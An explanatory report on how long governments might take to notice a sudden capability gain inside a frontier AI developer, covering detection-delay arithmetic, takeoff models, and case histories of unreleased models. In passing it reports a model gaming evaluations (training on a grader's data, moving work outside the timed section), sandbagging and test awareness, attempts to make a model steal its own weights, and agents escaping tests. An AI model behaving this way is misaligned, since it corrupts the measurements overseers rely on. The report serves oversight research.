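# How long governments could remain unaware of a sudden capability gain inside an AI developer

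## What developers know and governments do not

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its staff work with each new model before anyone else can, sometimes for weeks. A capability gain is a rise in what the developer's best model can do, whether or not the company has released that model. The detection delay is the time between that gain and a government understanding that it has happened. A delay of some months matters little to a government when AI improves slowly, but if AI systems come to do much of the research that improves AI, a developer could produce several generations of models in that time.

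### How a frontier model comes about

Developers begin work on a model by gathering an immense number of examples from across the internet, filtering out duplicates and harmful material, and putting the rest into a form the model can learn from. In pre-training, the model then learns general patterns from these examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by over 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Outsiders can see the size of a data centre, but only the developer's staff know what its chips are training and how well the training is going. A company that rents the chips to the developer would presumably notice a large job but would not learn how good the model is.

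Post-training turns the resulting base model into something useful. Staff train it further on chosen examples, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, testing it between rounds until they are satisfied with the results. These tests give the developer its first fair measure of what the model can do, and nobody outside sees the scores unless the company shares them. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as web search or tools for running code, and people start to use it. Internal deployment means using the model for real work inside the company without offering it to anyone outside. Release gives customers or the public access too.

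According to the same survey, recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from giving a model more computing power while it works on an answer. A developer can therefore get a markedly better system out of a base model it has had for months, without a giant new pre-training run that others might notice.

Anthropic documented these stages unusually well for Claude Mythos Preview, its model of early 2026. The *System Card* (2026), a public account of the model's testing, reports that early signs during training pointed to very strong general abilities. Staff were worried enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting colleagues use it widely. An early version went into internal use on 24 February. Testing showed that the model could, on its own, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.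 Anthropic gave it to outside groups for evaluation, including government organisations. It published the card on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, and gave only a small number of partners access to the model. The officials who tested the model knew of it sooner because Anthropic had decided to show it to them.

### Information asymmetry

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a deal knows more than the other about something that matters to both. Someone selling a used car, for example, has driven it and knows whether it is a "lemon", a car with hidden faults, but the buyer cannot tell. According to Econlib's summary, George Akerlof argued in 1970 that buyers allow for the chance of getting a lemon, which is why cars only a few months old sell for well below the price of new ones.

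Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that regulators have no independent means of finding out which internal systems a frontier developer has, what those systems can do or how staff use them. Powers to demand information do not solve this by themselves. A 2025 US federal bill would let officials obtain code, training data and the model itself on request, but they would first have to know what to request and from whom.

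Releasing a model narrows the gap between what its developer knows and what governments know. Customers complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and rivals compare it with their own products, all without the developer's help. A model deployed only inside the company gets no such scrutiny, and Kwon and Casper conclude that outsiders learn about it only when the company chooses. That is slightly too strong, since employees can talk and data centres are hard to hide, but these sources reveal far less than public use of a product does.

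The model a company uses internally may also differ from the version it sells. Companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research, and they may let an internal system read private code or start training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, as internally deployed, even when customers can buy the same model. The narrower sense, a model that nobody outside the company can try, matters more for the detection delay.

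Charnock and colleagues list facts that would help an outsider detect a sudden capability gain, including scores on tests of AI research skill, the share of a company's computing that goes to internal models, and how long those models work without human steering. Developers have reasons to keep these facts private. A compute figure can reveal a training run to competitors well before release, and news that one company has moved its chips to internal research may lead others to do the same.

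Some outsiders are allowed to examine developers' internal systems. Charnock and colleagues mention David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test non-public versions of the filters that guard their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* reported that the company had begun working with them by November. Meanwhile, six AI firms signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board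 oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The outside evaluators' access is voluntary too, and they work for third parties, so a government learns what they find only if an agreement or law provides for it.

### Automated AI research and fast takeoff

Automated AI research means AI systems designing, testing and building better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a frontier model into engineering (code, infrastructure and training runs) and research (choosing experiments and working out what to try next). By May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, but their research judgement lagged behind. Anthropic took 129 moments when a human researcher had gone off on a detour and asked its models for a better next step. Another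 Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64% of the time. Since Anthropic picked moments where the human had done badly, the figure does not show that the model had better judgement overall, and people still set the goals. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In November, ABC News's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

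Fast takeoff is a period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it within days to months. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Better AI would do better research, which would yield better AI. Nobody knows how fast that loop would run. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow it, and Anthropic allows that present trends may flatten, though it thinks this unlikely. The detection delay depends partly on where a takeoff would begin. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them. They think some may only ever be used there, because a company that leads in AI can use its best models to extend its lead. They warn that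 an "intelligence explosion" inside one company could let that company gather power undetected.

### Why a gain is not an incident

California and New York each set a deadline for large developers to report what their laws call critical safety incidents, in which something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. But a model can get better at what its developers want without anything going wrong, which leaves them no incident to report. Kwon and Casper argue that incident reports in general capture failures but leave out the ordinary operation that comes before them.

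Anthropic found Mythos Preview's leap in hacking ability by testing for it. The company also described a few troubling actions by early internal versions, but the gain would have been just as large if the model had behaved perfectly, and it would still have mattered to governments. Once such a model exists, anyone who runs a common operating system faces a new risk, even if its developer is careful with it, because other developers may soon build one as good. A gain in research ability also matters because it can make the next gain come sooner.

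An incident can expose a capability gain, as when AI agents break out of a test and show what they can do. A government that relied on incidents would miss any gain that didn't cause one.

Gains are also harder to date. Kwon and Casper imagine a developer that assesses a system in January and then adjusts it every day through February, with more training, new tools and new ways of working. By March the system's abilities may have changed substantially, but the company may not have to update anyone if each change was too small to count under its own criteria.

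### The four parts of the detection delay

The delay has four parts. Recognition time runs from the gain until the developer notices it. Waiting time runs from there until a duty to report arises, and the event or date that creates the duty is the reporting trigger. Filing time is how long the developer then takes to send the report. Understanding time is how long officials take to grasp what they have received. In symbols,

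$$D = R + W + F + U$$

Suppose a developer finishes a round of post-training on 3 March, and the new model can do in an afternoon what takes a good research team a week. The developer must send its regulator a quarterly internal-use report, which is a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. California and New York both have rules like this, but the dates in this example are invented.

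| Part | What happens | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Staff take the high scores for a fault in the test, rerun it, and find that the gain is real | 3–17 March | 14 |
| Waiting | Nothing has gone wrong, so the developer owes no incident report; the quarter ends on 31 March | 17–31 March | 14 |
| Filing | Safety staff and lawyers draft the summary and send it | 31 March–20 April | 20 |
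| Understanding | An official reads that models now do research with less supervision, asks what that means in practice, and eventually gets a clear answer | 20 April–11 May | 21 |

The total delay is 69 days, and much of the waiting time depends on luck. If the staff had recognised the gain on 1 April, 29 days after it happened, the new quarter would have had 90 days left, and the delay would have been 160 days with the same filing and understanding time. A stricter filing deadline would shorten only the 20 days of filing time. Understanding time depends partly on what the report contains. Kwon and Casper note that the two state laws require summaries but not the underlying test data, so the official in the example has little to go on except the company's own description. If the developer never notices the gain, or treats it as a series of minor changes, it may file its report on time without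 mentioning the gain.

### Several channels at once

A formal report is only one way for the news to get out. An employee may tell an official. Someone with no tie to the company may pick up an outside indicator, a sign of a secret advance that people can observe without the developer's cooperation. These channels run at the same time, so the fastest one sets the date of first notice:

$$T_{\text{notice}} = \min(T_{\text{report}},\ T_{\text{employee}},\ T_{\text{outside}})$$

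If an engineer at the hypothetical developer calls the regulator on 24 March, the regulator first learns of the capability gain 21 days after it happens, rather than 48 days after, when the report arrives.

The detection delay continues after first notice, because the engineer may have no test results to show and the official may not believe the story. Such calls are also far from certain. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee has to recognise the issue, see why a regulator would care, and accept a risk to their career despite legal protection. A call's main use may be to tell officials what to ask for, since a power to request documents doesn't give them that knowledge. If they ask at once, they might understand the gain weeks earlier than 11 May, but the call saves them no time if they wait for the quarterly report to confirm it.

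## How fast AI could improve and what a delay would hide

Whether officials hear of a capability gain after 21 days or after 48 matters more the further AI gets in the meantime. The progress multiplier, $m$, is the number of times faster AI improves than at a chosen ordinary pace. If it stays constant during a detection delay of $D$ days, the delay hides

$$H = m \times D$$

days of ordinary progress. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days, while a gain that nobody has to report until the quarter ends can stay hidden for about 90. At a multiplier of 10, 72 hours hide 30 days of ordinary progress, 15 days hide five months, and 90 days hide about two and a half years.

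The formula needs a measure of ordinary progress. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 14 points on the index equal roughly one year of ordinary progress.

### The pace in late 2026

Outside tests showed no acceleration until the autumn. The US think tank IFP noted that Anthropic's own benchmarks showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but that Epoch's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August. In November, Epoch gave Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, a score of 174, which was above the earlier trend and five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days.

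In August the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the index at 161. It then rose 13 points to 174 in about three months, which would have taken eleven months at the ordinary pace. The old trend does seem to have broken, but those two dates don't reliably show that progress is nearly four times as fast, because the record moves in jumps as companies release models.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When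 METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the data understated Anthropic's earlier scores or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The best estimate for late 2026 is a multiplier of about 2, for one company and on tasks with clear answers, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure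 were nearer 1.3 or 3.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents, working alone, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. These figures show how quickly automation is spreading, but not how many times faster research is going, since a company can automate half its tasks and still have to wait for people to do the other half.

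Such measurements may get worse just when governments need them. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, partly because of cost. METR has long rated models by how long their tasks would take a person, so as the tasks get longer, it has to pay people to work more hours for comparison.

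### From faster researchers to faster progress

A company whose researchers work ten times faster does not improve its models ten times faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate to show how large the difference could be. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and the quality of its algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of the researchers' speed, so researchers have to work four to nine times faster. Because they find the easy improvements first, they need a larger speedup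 over time to sustain the doubled pace. Cotra guesses that the speedup needed today is about tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold, which fits surprisingly well, but self-reports deserve little weight. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

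By Cotra's arithmetic, a multiplier of 10 would require researchers to work more than a hundred times faster than they would without AI, unless computing power also grew faster. Nobody has observed such a speedup, which belongs to the scenarios where AI does nearly all the research.

### Models of a takeoff

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI systems able to do all AI research could improve their own software in a runaway loop without any additional chips. Whether the loop speeds up or fizzles out depends on a number usually called $r$: how many times the software doubles in quality each time the total research effort so far doubles. When AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good does twice as much research per day. In the simplest version, each doubling then takes

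$$b = 2^{\,1/r \,-\, 1}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r$ is 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates until it meets some physical limit. If $r$ is exactly 1, doublings arrive at a steady rate. At 0.8, each takes about 1.2 times as long, and the loop gradually slows.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate how much such an explosion would speed up AI progress. Their model has three main unknowns: how much full automation initially speeds up research, the value of $r$, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Assuming that AI has already taken over the research, they thought it about 60% likely that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% likely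 that more than ten years of progress would.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also covers the stages leading to that point. AI first takes over coding, then acquires research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher, and finally improves itself. Once coding is automatic, better coding helps less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. The outcome then depends largely on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case it does not, and with taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% each takes at most 0.7 times as long as the last.

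Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated a 30% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within one year and a 60% chance within three years. The group defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In August 2026 the group began to simulate the training runs that turn better algorithms into better models, and this made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

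After METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that it implied a speed-up multiplier of 1.7 from AI alone. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for automated coding, an easier milestone, had been the middle of 2032. The change shows how quickly informed people can fall behind events, but a forecast that moves by five years in eleven months is poor support for any particular date, and the new one rests more on METR's partly redacted report than on any other evidence.

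METR's own forecast is more cautious about the mechanism. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa assumes that software efficiency $S$ grows at the rate

$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{\,1-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is human labour, $f$ is the share of research tasks AI can do, and $C$ is computing power. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and the larger $\beta$ is, the faster improvements get harder to find. People work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so the same staff finish those tasks twice as fast when half of all tasks are automated, and a hundred times as fast when 99% are.

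In Kwa's model, the automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it, and superhuman research taste is left out. His median simulation still passes 99% in 2032, and by 2035 research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. He calls the parameter values educated guesses. The model forecasts when automation will arrive, and he warns that the takeoff afterwards could be faster than it suggests if AI develops much better research taste than people have.

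### What could hold progress back

The most concrete limit is computing power for experiments. Kwa's parameter ranges imply that $\alpha$ lies between about 0.1 and 0.35. If AI automated 99% of the work while computing power stayed fixed, people would get through the remaining tasks a hundred times as fast, but research output would rise only 1.6 to 5 times. Cotra's square root would turn a hundredfold speed-up into a tenfold one. The estimates differ partly because Cotra imagines people who think and work faster, whereas Kwa's model treats automation more like hiring extra people, who get in each other's way. Neither exponent comes from direct measurement. Lifland suspects that companies with vast amounts of AI labour would turn to research that needs fewer experiments, which would loosen the limit.

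Developers also have to train a model with a new algorithm before it makes the model more capable, and training from scratch can take months. Eth and Davidson accept this as a bottleneck but think that developers could find ways around it. Developers can already get large gains without training from scratch, by post-training an old base model. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project rules out any takeoff shorter than six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for steps that nobody has thought of.

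The AI Futures Project has already revised one forecast partly because its model mishandled diminishing returns. The earlier model, behind the group's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in effect assumed that permanently doubling research output would permanently double the pace of software improvement. But if each improvement takes more work than the last, the speedup from a fixed boost to research fades. When the group corrected this and lowered its estimates of how much early AI systems help, its median date for superhuman coding became about two years later.

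Some tasks may also resist automation. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research could go at most ten times faster. OpenAI's results show that automation is still uneven. IFP warns that gains on problems with checkable answers may not carry over to messier work, and METR's benchmark evidence has the same weakness. IFP also thinks full automation might only keep the present trend going, with AI labour making up for ideas getting harder to find.

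These objections do not rule out a multiplier of about 2, because METR measured that multiplier in a company that already had limited chips, slow training runs and tasks that only people could do. They are much stronger against a multiplier of 10 that lasts for months. Some people who once leaned towards gradual change have since changed their minds. Paul Christiano argued for a slow takeoff in his essay *Takeoff speeds*, but now expects very rapid progress very soon, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which also lists many sceptics.

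### When the multiplier grows

If AI does speed up its own improvement, the multiplier will rise while officials are still in the dark. Suppose that it starts at $m_0$ and doubles every $T$ days. After $t$ days it stands at $m_0 \times 2^{t/T}$, and adding up the progress over the whole delay gives

$$H = \int_0^D m_0\, 2^{t/T}\, dt = \frac{m_0\, T}{\ln 2}\left(2^{D/T} - 1\right)$$

If AI progress starts at 3 times the ordinary rate and that multiplier doubles every 30 days, a 90-day delay hides about 909 days of ordinary progress, compared with 270 if the multiplier stays at 3. The table gives the hidden progress in days.

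| Delay | Constant 2 | Constant 3 | Constant 10 | Starts at 3, doubles every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 6 | 9 | 30 | 9 |
| 15 days | 30 | 45 | 150 | 54 |
| 90 days | 180 | 270 | 900 | 909 |

Growth hardly changes the total over a three-day delay, but it more than triples the total over ninety days. Of the 909 days of hidden progress, 519 come in the last 30 days of the delay, so a government that learned of the gain after 60 days instead of 90 would miss less than half as much progress.

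A doubling every 30 days is much faster than anything observed so far. In one of their runs, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI's contribution rose from a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026 to 1.7 in November, or about one doubling a year. If the multiplier started at 2 and grew at that rate, a 90-day delay would hide 196 days of ordinary progress, compared with 180 if it didn't grow. The simple product $m \times D$ is accurate enough at today's pace, and the second formula matters once a takeoff is under way.

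### What the formulas leave out

Exponential growth cannot go on for long. A multiplier that started at 3 and doubled every 30 days would pass 12,000 within a year, but shortages of chips or ideas would slow it well before then. The second formula is therefore only accurate for delays of a few months.

Both formulas also treat progress as steady, whereas a company's best model improves in steps. At a multiplier of 10, a three-day delay may hide no new model, or it may hide one that reflects a year of work. The multiplier applies only to AI. Officials still need as long to hold a meeting, and power companies to repair their software, so if 30 days of ordinary progress happens in three days, they have only three days to prepare.

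The most serious omission is that dangerous abilities may not grow smoothly with ordinary progress. An index that averages many skills can climb steadily while a particular skill stays useless for a year and then becomes formidable within weeks, so nobody can tell from the index how far a model is from a dangerous ability. Suppose a model needs another 200 days of ordinary progress before it can break into a well-defended power grid unaided. At a multiplier of 10, it gets there in 20 days. A government that learns of the original gain after 15 days then has five days left, and one that learns after 90 days is ten weeks late. If the ability is only 100 days of ordinary progress away, the model has it by day 10 and both governments are too late.

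## How long models stay inside a company, and when the company knows what they can do

Developers rarely publish when they began using a new model internally, so outsiders can seldom tell how long it was in use before its release. Even the company's own staff may spend part of that time finding out how good the model is.

### Four models and their dates

OpenAI announced its 2025 mathematics model long before it had a product to sell. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei posted that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, scoring 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. In the same thread, which Simon Willison copied onto a weblog, Wei wrote that OpenAI did not plan to release anything that good at mathematics for several months. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO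 Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three people had reached this result in two months. That puts the start of their work around mid-May, so the model was probably only weeks old when the public heard of it. The Decoder (2025) reported that Jerry Tworek of OpenAI thought a public release possible by the end of the year and later promised a "much better version" in the coming months. The date when customers first got the same ability is unknown.

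Claude Mythos Preview is the only model of the four with a known first day of internal use, 24 February 2026. The public learned of it by accident 30 days later, on 26 March, when *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was already testing it with selected customers. The company had left a draft blog post in a data store that anyone could search, and Fortune (2026) found that it contained the model's name and a warning of unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

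Some officials may have known before the leak. On 29 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. On 10 April, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, wrote that the company had warned officials at least a month earlier, which would mean by about 10 March. Nolan credits this to Axios, but the 29 March Axios article gives no date for the first warning. Officials knew within 33 days of the first internal use, and perhaps within 14.

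An agency could be told about the model without being able to try it. A company official told Defense One (2026) that Anthropic had briefed senior people at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks, power plants and other essential services. Two weeks after the announcement of 7 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA still had no access to the model, although other agencies were using it. Some government testers had it before the announcement, but Anthropic does not say from when. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, reported that the company was adding about 150 organisations to its first 50 or so partners. There was still no general release by then, 98 days after internal use began.

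There is less public evidence about the models behind the mathematical results of late 2026. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, credited the work to an "internal frontier model". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, put the number of papers at 722 and noted that OpenAI had not released the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, of which the model had fully solved 63%. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. Mathematicians could judge the proofs but could not tell how long the company had been working with a model this good.

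On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The Record reported that an internal Claude model had found the results. NIST, the US standards agency, had assessed them by 3 December, but Anthropic may have told officials earlier.

| Model | First internal use | First public news | Release | When a government was told |
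|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Unknown; work began around mid-May 2025 | 19 July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 26 March 2026, by a leak | To partners, 7 April 2026 | By 29 March 2026, perhaps by 10 March |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Unknown | By 6 October 2026 | Not by 7 October 2026 | Unknown |
| Anthropic's cryptography model | Unknown | By 30 November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown; NIST had the results by 3 December 2026 |

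A single measured gap is weak evidence about the industry, especially when it comes from a company that chose to publish the date. The gap also understates how long the gain existed, because the first signs of Mythos's abilities appeared during training, an unknown number of days or weeks before 24 February.

### What keeps a model inside and what gets it out

Writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues explain why a company might keep its best model to itself. AI researchers are its scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do their job may be worth more to the company developing the next model than serving customers. They therefore expect companies to cut back on outside releases.

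Mythos was valuable to Anthropic internally even while the company held it back from customers. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that they were about four times as productive with Mythos as they would be with no AI. But Anthropic gave security as its reason for the limited release, and it published a long account of the model, which a company trying to keep the model secret would not have done. Mythos is therefore weak evidence that companies hold models back to beat their rivals.

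Competition also pushes companies to release models. According to Nolan, when Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI was reportedly preparing a model, known internally as "Spud", that might match it at hacking. Emanuel Salmona, who runs a security company, told Nolan that people at Anthropic expected such abilities to be widely available within 6 to 18 months. A company that waits that long to release a model has little to sell that its rivals don't also offer. Companies can also gain prestige from a result without releasing a product, which may be why OpenAI announced its olympiad score so quickly. Some analysts dismissed the limited releases of 2026 as marketing.

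Security concerns can instead delay a release. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good outputs, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs could not resume until they met stricter security rules. Such delays hide less of a capability gain than their length suggests, because the company also improves its models more slowly during them.

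Governments can also hold models back. Paganini (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* that the Trump administration ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to restrict its two most capable models to US citizens. Such a restriction keeps a model from customers without adding to the detection delay, at least for the government that imposes it.

The law may apply to a model even if the company keeps it off the market. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. They also want companies to write a system card before internal use begins and share it with the relevant agencies. For Mythos, officials would have received a system card by 24 February, six weeks before the public one.

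### What a five-month gap hides

Suppose a company keeps a model to itself for five months, about as long as Tworek thought the olympiad model might take to reach the public. At the ordinary pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the hidden progress is

$$14 \times \frac{5}{12} \approx 5.8 \text{ points}$$

That is slightly more than the five points by which Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record in November 2026. So even in ordinary times, a government that looked only at released models would be about one record-breaking model behind. With a progress multiplier of 2, METR's rough estimate for Anthropic, the same five months would leave it nearly 12 points behind.

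Over the 42 days between Mythos's first internal use and its announcement, the ordinary trend would add only 1.6 points. The hidden gain was probably larger, because Mythos was a jump in capability. Anthropic fitted separate straight lines to its earlier and recent models on its own version of the index, and found that the recent line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on where it split the data. This estimate is very uncertain because few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos precisely. The yearly trend gives a fair estimate of the average gain hidden across many models, but it can be far off for any one of them.

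People also disagree about how much of the jump was new. Nolan reports that the security firm AISLE gave small, freely available models some of the code in which Mythos had found flaws, and they found several of the same flaws. But AISLE already knew which passages to show them. Mythos had to find the flaws in very large programs and then prove that they were exploitable, which Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan says is the hard part.

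### When developers run their tests

How soon a company recognizes a new capability depends first on when it tests. Anthropic saves copies of a model, or snapshots, at several points in training and runs automated tests on many of them. Trials with human experts take longer. For Mythos, biologists and chemists worked with an earlier snapshot whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. The company used automated scores to check that this snapshot was about as capable in those fields as the finished model.

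Before Mythos, Anthropic let staff use a snapshot as soon as the tests run during training suggested it was ready. During the 24-hour review of Mythos, a small group kept the model away from the tools that let it act on company systems while staff from several teams ran about a dozen quick checks at the same time. For example, they replayed a week of real internal coding requests and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They found no sign of coherent hidden goals and recommended going ahead.

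The review missed the worst behaviour that staff later saw. Anthropic's retrospective gives several reasons. The automated tester could not realistically simulate the very long sessions in which problems tended to arise. The worst actions were rare, so finding them required many sessions. The 24-hour limit also led people to look for the most blatant failures.

Outside testers come in later and can test only what the company gives them. METR and Epoch AI both examined Mythos before the announcement, but a model that the company never intends to release might not get any outside testing.

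Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous abilities, a model that reaches the High threshold must have safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the Critical threshold must have them during development, even if the company has no plans to deploy it. Until someone recognises that a model may be Critical, staff can go on developing it under weaker rules. A company can avoid part of this problem by assuming in advance that a model may reach a threshold. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

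### Why a first score can be too low

A test measures the model together with its instructions, its tools and the time it gets. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to make a program run faster. Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos, made the program 190 times faster with the standard supporting software and 427 times faster with an experimental version. Anthropic treats a speed-up of 200 times as equal to eight hours of human work and 300 times as equal to 40 hours. The experimental software therefore raised the same model's result from the equivalent of just under a working day of human work to more than a working week. The higher result also exceeded Mythos's best listed speed-up of 399 times. A company that tested Opus 4.6 only with the standard software would have underestimated what the model could already do.

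Ordinary mistakes can also lead a company to underestimate its models. During the Mythos evaluations, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) when they could handle a million. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6, and its earlier conclusions stood. More generally, the company admitted that late in the process it had found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating its models.

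Outside testers face tighter limits. In one test, Mythos completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, and it was still improving when it reached the token limit. In another, testers gave it a machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five unpublished insights. Mythos rediscovered four of them, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two, but Mythos had little time for experiments. Anthropic treats both results as lower bounds on what Mythos can do.

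Easy tests also leave a company unsure how capable its model is. Mythos solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, on each of ten attempts. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test requires.

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the areas where it is still developing evaluations. Anthropic examined activity inside Mythos and estimated that the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of sessions in the company's main behavioural test suite. A model can recognise a test without hiding an ability, and Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use. The 29% figure raises more concern about behavioural tests than about capability tests.

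Scores can also be too high. In one task Mythos found the data that the grader would use and trained on it, and in another it moved work outside the part of the program that the test timed. Anthropic discarded the affected results, but it had to find them first. In the first weeks of internal use, several staff members also mistakenly thought that Mythos had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. Checks like these lengthen recognition time, but without them a company would pass false alarms to the government.

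### Developers surprised by their own models

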